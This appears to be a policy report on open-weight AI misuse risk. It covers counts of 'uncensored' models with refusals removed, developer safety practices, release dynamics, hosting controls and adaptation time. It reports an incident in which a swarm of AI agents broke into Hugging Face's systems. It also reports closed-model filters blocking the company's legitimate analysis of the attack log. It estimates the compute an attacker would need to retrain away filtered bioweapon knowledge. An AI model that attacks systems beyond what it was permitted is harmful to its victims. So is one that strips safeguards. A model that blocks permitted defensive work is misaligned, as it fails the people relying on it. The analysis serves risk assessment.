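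The length of the lag is the premise most likely to change, and there is little evidence for it outside hacking. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. Such comparisons are rare for biology, but this one covers a single open-weight model, and SaferAI did not give an exact number of months.

### Counts of models with their refusals removed

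Three groups of researchers have searched Hugging Face for models that people offer as "uncensored". Their totals differ because they count different things.

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories of text models that match a list of keywords |
| Lin and colleagues | 17,104 | Candidate text models, before the researchers decided which were uncensored |
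| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Original modified models |
| 10a Labs | 8,164 | Compressed copies of modified models |

Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay" and "unlock", so some of the 8,608 models may never have had refusals removed. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used search terms such as "lewd" as well as "uncensored", so they needed a second step to sort the candidates. According to 10a Labs, this left about 11,000 uncensored models.

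10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. An AI classifier sorted 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. That left 12,182 model repositories (including 547 merges), or about 0.5% of the 2.43 million on Hugging Face at the start of 2026. Nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The search did not cover ModelScope or private repositories.

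These totals can't be combined into a trend, but the 10a Labs data show a trend within a single method. People published about 89 original modified models a month until an automated tool came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of publishers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. Most of the tool's users published more than one model, so the increase didn't come only from newcomers trying it once.

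### More copies and more developers

Most of this growth adds little risk of a new kind. The most common modified models are small enough to run on a laptop, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Extra copies of such a model can't do anything the first one couldn't, but they do make it easier to run and harder to remove.

Ease of use seems to matter more than the number of models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, months before the jump in modified models, as more people used Ollama, a program that installs models with a single command. The classifier labelled 411 of the applications explicitly malicious. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven GitHub stars each, so few seem to have attracted much attention.

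Growth in the number of developers near the frontier is more serious, because each one can publish a dangerous model that all the others would withhold. Suppose each developer would withhold such a model with probability 0.9 and decides independently. The chance that all n of them withhold it is

0.9ⁿ

This gives 0.59 for five developers and 0.12 for twenty. Nobody has become less careful, but with twenty developers publication is likely.

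In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several well-meaning people each estimate whether an action would do good, and any of them can take it without the others' consent. The estimates contain errors, so whoever overestimates the benefit most may act even when everyone else thinks it unwise. If the action is harmful, the chance that somebody takes it rises with the size of the group. In the example above, 0.1 would be each developer's chance of wrongly judging the release safe.

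The curse applies only to releases that are actually harmful. If a release would do good but each of twenty developers independently has a 90% chance of wrongly holding it back, there is an 88% chance that at least one will publish it. So the calculation supports restraint only when there is separate reason to think a model is dangerous.

Independence is the weakest assumption. Leading open-weight developers read the same test results, and many of them answer to the same government in Beijing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government orders everyone to withhold a model, and that without an order each developer withholds it with probability 0.8. Each one still withholds it 90% of the time overall, but the group behaves very differently:

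| Developers | All withhold, independent decisions | All withhold, with a possible common order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

A common rule therefore becomes more valuable as the number of developers grows, provided that it applies to all of them. Competition can lower each developer's probability of withholding below 0.9, because a developer who expects a rival to publish anyway may see little point in waiting.

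Five developers is closer to the present situation than twenty, since only DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai held the open-weight record on Epoch AI's index in the first five months of 2026. But 0.9 is probably too high, given how these companies handle safety.

### What open-weight developers do about safety

In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both medical and weapons uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 also never refused CAISI's long exploit-development tasks, though it did refuse most of the openly malicious requests it was given. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like the exploit-development tasks than the openly malicious requests.

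Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Such a framework sets out which capabilities would be too dangerous to release and how the company would check for them. The Next Web reports that Z.ai also did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the findings.

SaferAI's findings concern one model, but broader reviews have had similar results. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to models that anyone can modify. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four practices for one family and none of them for most families. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the developers released these models before the practices were proposed.

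The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. DeepSeek and Mistral are among the best-known publishers of open weights, and Mistral came last. But Meta, which became known for open weights through Llama, rose from sixth place to fourth, so publishing weights doesn't inevitably lead to poor safety practice.

Developers also have no common rule for releasing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes release as a decision each developer makes on its own judgement, and *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to publish an advanced model. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly leave out open models.

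Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and publicly cited safety as the reason. A researcher at Concordia AI told reporters that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had done this before. Because the delay was short, it is better evidence that Z.ai will postpone a release over safety concerns than that it will withhold one.

### Risk compared with existing tools

Many defenders of open weights argue that the danger of a release should be measured only by the harm it adds beyond what attackers can already do with search engines, ordinary hacking software, jailbroken closed models and older open-weight models. Policy researchers call this added harm marginal risk, and NTIA used the idea in its 2024 report. This is a sensible way to judge a release, because withholding a model achieves little if criminals already have something just as good.

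GLM-5.3 gives this view some support. Anthropic warned about the model's hacking ability in September 2026. But by 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *The ATOM Report*, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026).

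Thirty-nine days is a short time, though, and the traces attackers leave rarely show which model they used. In November, Britain's NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that began at about the same time, but it did not name GLM-5.3, so the timing at most suggests a link.

The measured risk of a release also depends on the starting point for comparison. Suppose each new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of breaking into a certain network by 5 percentage points. No release looks alarming compared with the one before it, but ten releases raise the chance by 50 points. If every release were measured against the same fixed date, regulators could see the total increase and whether the last release or an earlier one added most of the risk.

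### What defenders gain

Defenders can use open-weight models too, and Hugging Face had to in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents, which turned out to be OpenAI's, broke into part of its systems over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with closed models, but the providers' filters blocked them because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker.

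Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model's open weights helped it recover by letting it finish an analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending stolen passwords or attack data outside the company. A closed developer's models had carried out the attack, so keeping weights closed did not protect Hugging Face.

Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises companies to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack. Closed developers could also give vetted security teams looser filters. This would solve the blocking problem, but the teams' data would still leave their company.

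Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster. Unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week. Both could be right about different organisations. Hugging Face had the engineers and servers to run one of the largest open-weight models at short notice, but few hospitals do.

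### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be harder to undo after a model is published than training the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters, then trying to restore the knowledge with further training. The models substantially resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, and the filtering had not noticeably harmed their other abilities.

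Resistance of this kind has a price that an attacker can calculate. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A data-centre chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about nine hours for the training. Chip time is therefore a small obstacle, and an attacker with a larger budget could train for longer than the researchers. Collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of specialised text may be much harder than getting the chip time, particularly for a novice.

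The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering would therefore protect less against people who already have the right documents than against people who don't know what to look for.

Filtering is poorly suited to hacking because hacking relies on ordinary programming skills, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did well in AISI's tests despite Moonshot's efforts to limit it. Filtering can also hold a capability back only if it is common practice among leading developers, because everyone can get the capability from a single unfiltered model of equal strength.

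Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. Developers elsewhere could then copy the safeguards. This might work for techniques that cost little to adopt, but the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models wouldn't be eligible for the money.

### Hosts and platforms

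Some control remains after a model is published. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that people get uncensored models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary companies and can delete what they host. By contrast, after House lawmakers watched a demonstration of such models, Representative Andy Ogles described them as available on a kind of black market.

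Copying is also concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and the top 20 publishers in Sokhansanj's data had nearly 86% of downloads. Acting against a few accounts would therefore affect far more copies than pursuing a thousand individual producers.

One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs reports that copies of the same models still exist elsewhere.

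Many copies of open models also run outside any platform's control. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half let the model use tools, for example to execute code. A core of 23,000 machines generated most of the activity. The scan could find only machines exposed to the public internet, and many of their owners presumably have harmless purposes.

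Control through hosts works better for the largest models. Hardly anyone can run Kimi K3 at home, so a criminal group without its own data-centre chips has to rent some, and the rental company can check its customers. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. A determined group could still rent from a careless or foreign company. Even so, hosts have the most influence over the models that governments worry about most, at least until models with similar abilities can run on a gaming card.

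### Using the preparation time

If controls only delay the spread of a capability, their value depends on what people do during the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general availability. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by controlling chips, keeping weights secret and using technical safeguards.

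Toner thinks such a system could not last, because reproducing a given capability becomes cheaper every year. Nuclear controls would face the same problem if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

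Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who builds and spreads a technology becomes less feasible as more companies can build it, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore want society to adapt as well.

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Toner offers these as a sketch rather than expert recommendations. Many of them would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

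Delaying open releases lengthens the buffer by making it end later, and better forecasts lengthen it by letting defenders start before the capability arrives. Toner therefore supports limited delays but rejects the aim of preventing access forever. Supporters of strict control might answer that they wanted a series of delays all along, and Toner accepts that some of them mean roughly this.

Mythos Preview was an early trial of the idea. Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report for Anthropic. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and every affected organisation has to install it. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits took advantage of the delay between writing the fix and installing it.

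As a hypothetical example, a hospital might need one month to learn of a threat and nine more to replace its vulnerable systems. With a lag of four to seven months, it would finish three to six months too late. Replacing the systems a month faster would help as much as delaying the open-weight release by a month. Large organisations often take longer than a few months to replace old equipment.

Governments have known about the deadline since at least June 2026, when leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported at the time that political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

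Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. New techniques could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving defenders little warning. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to this, because Moonshot made it by further training Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Another group with enough chips and skill could have tried the same in private.
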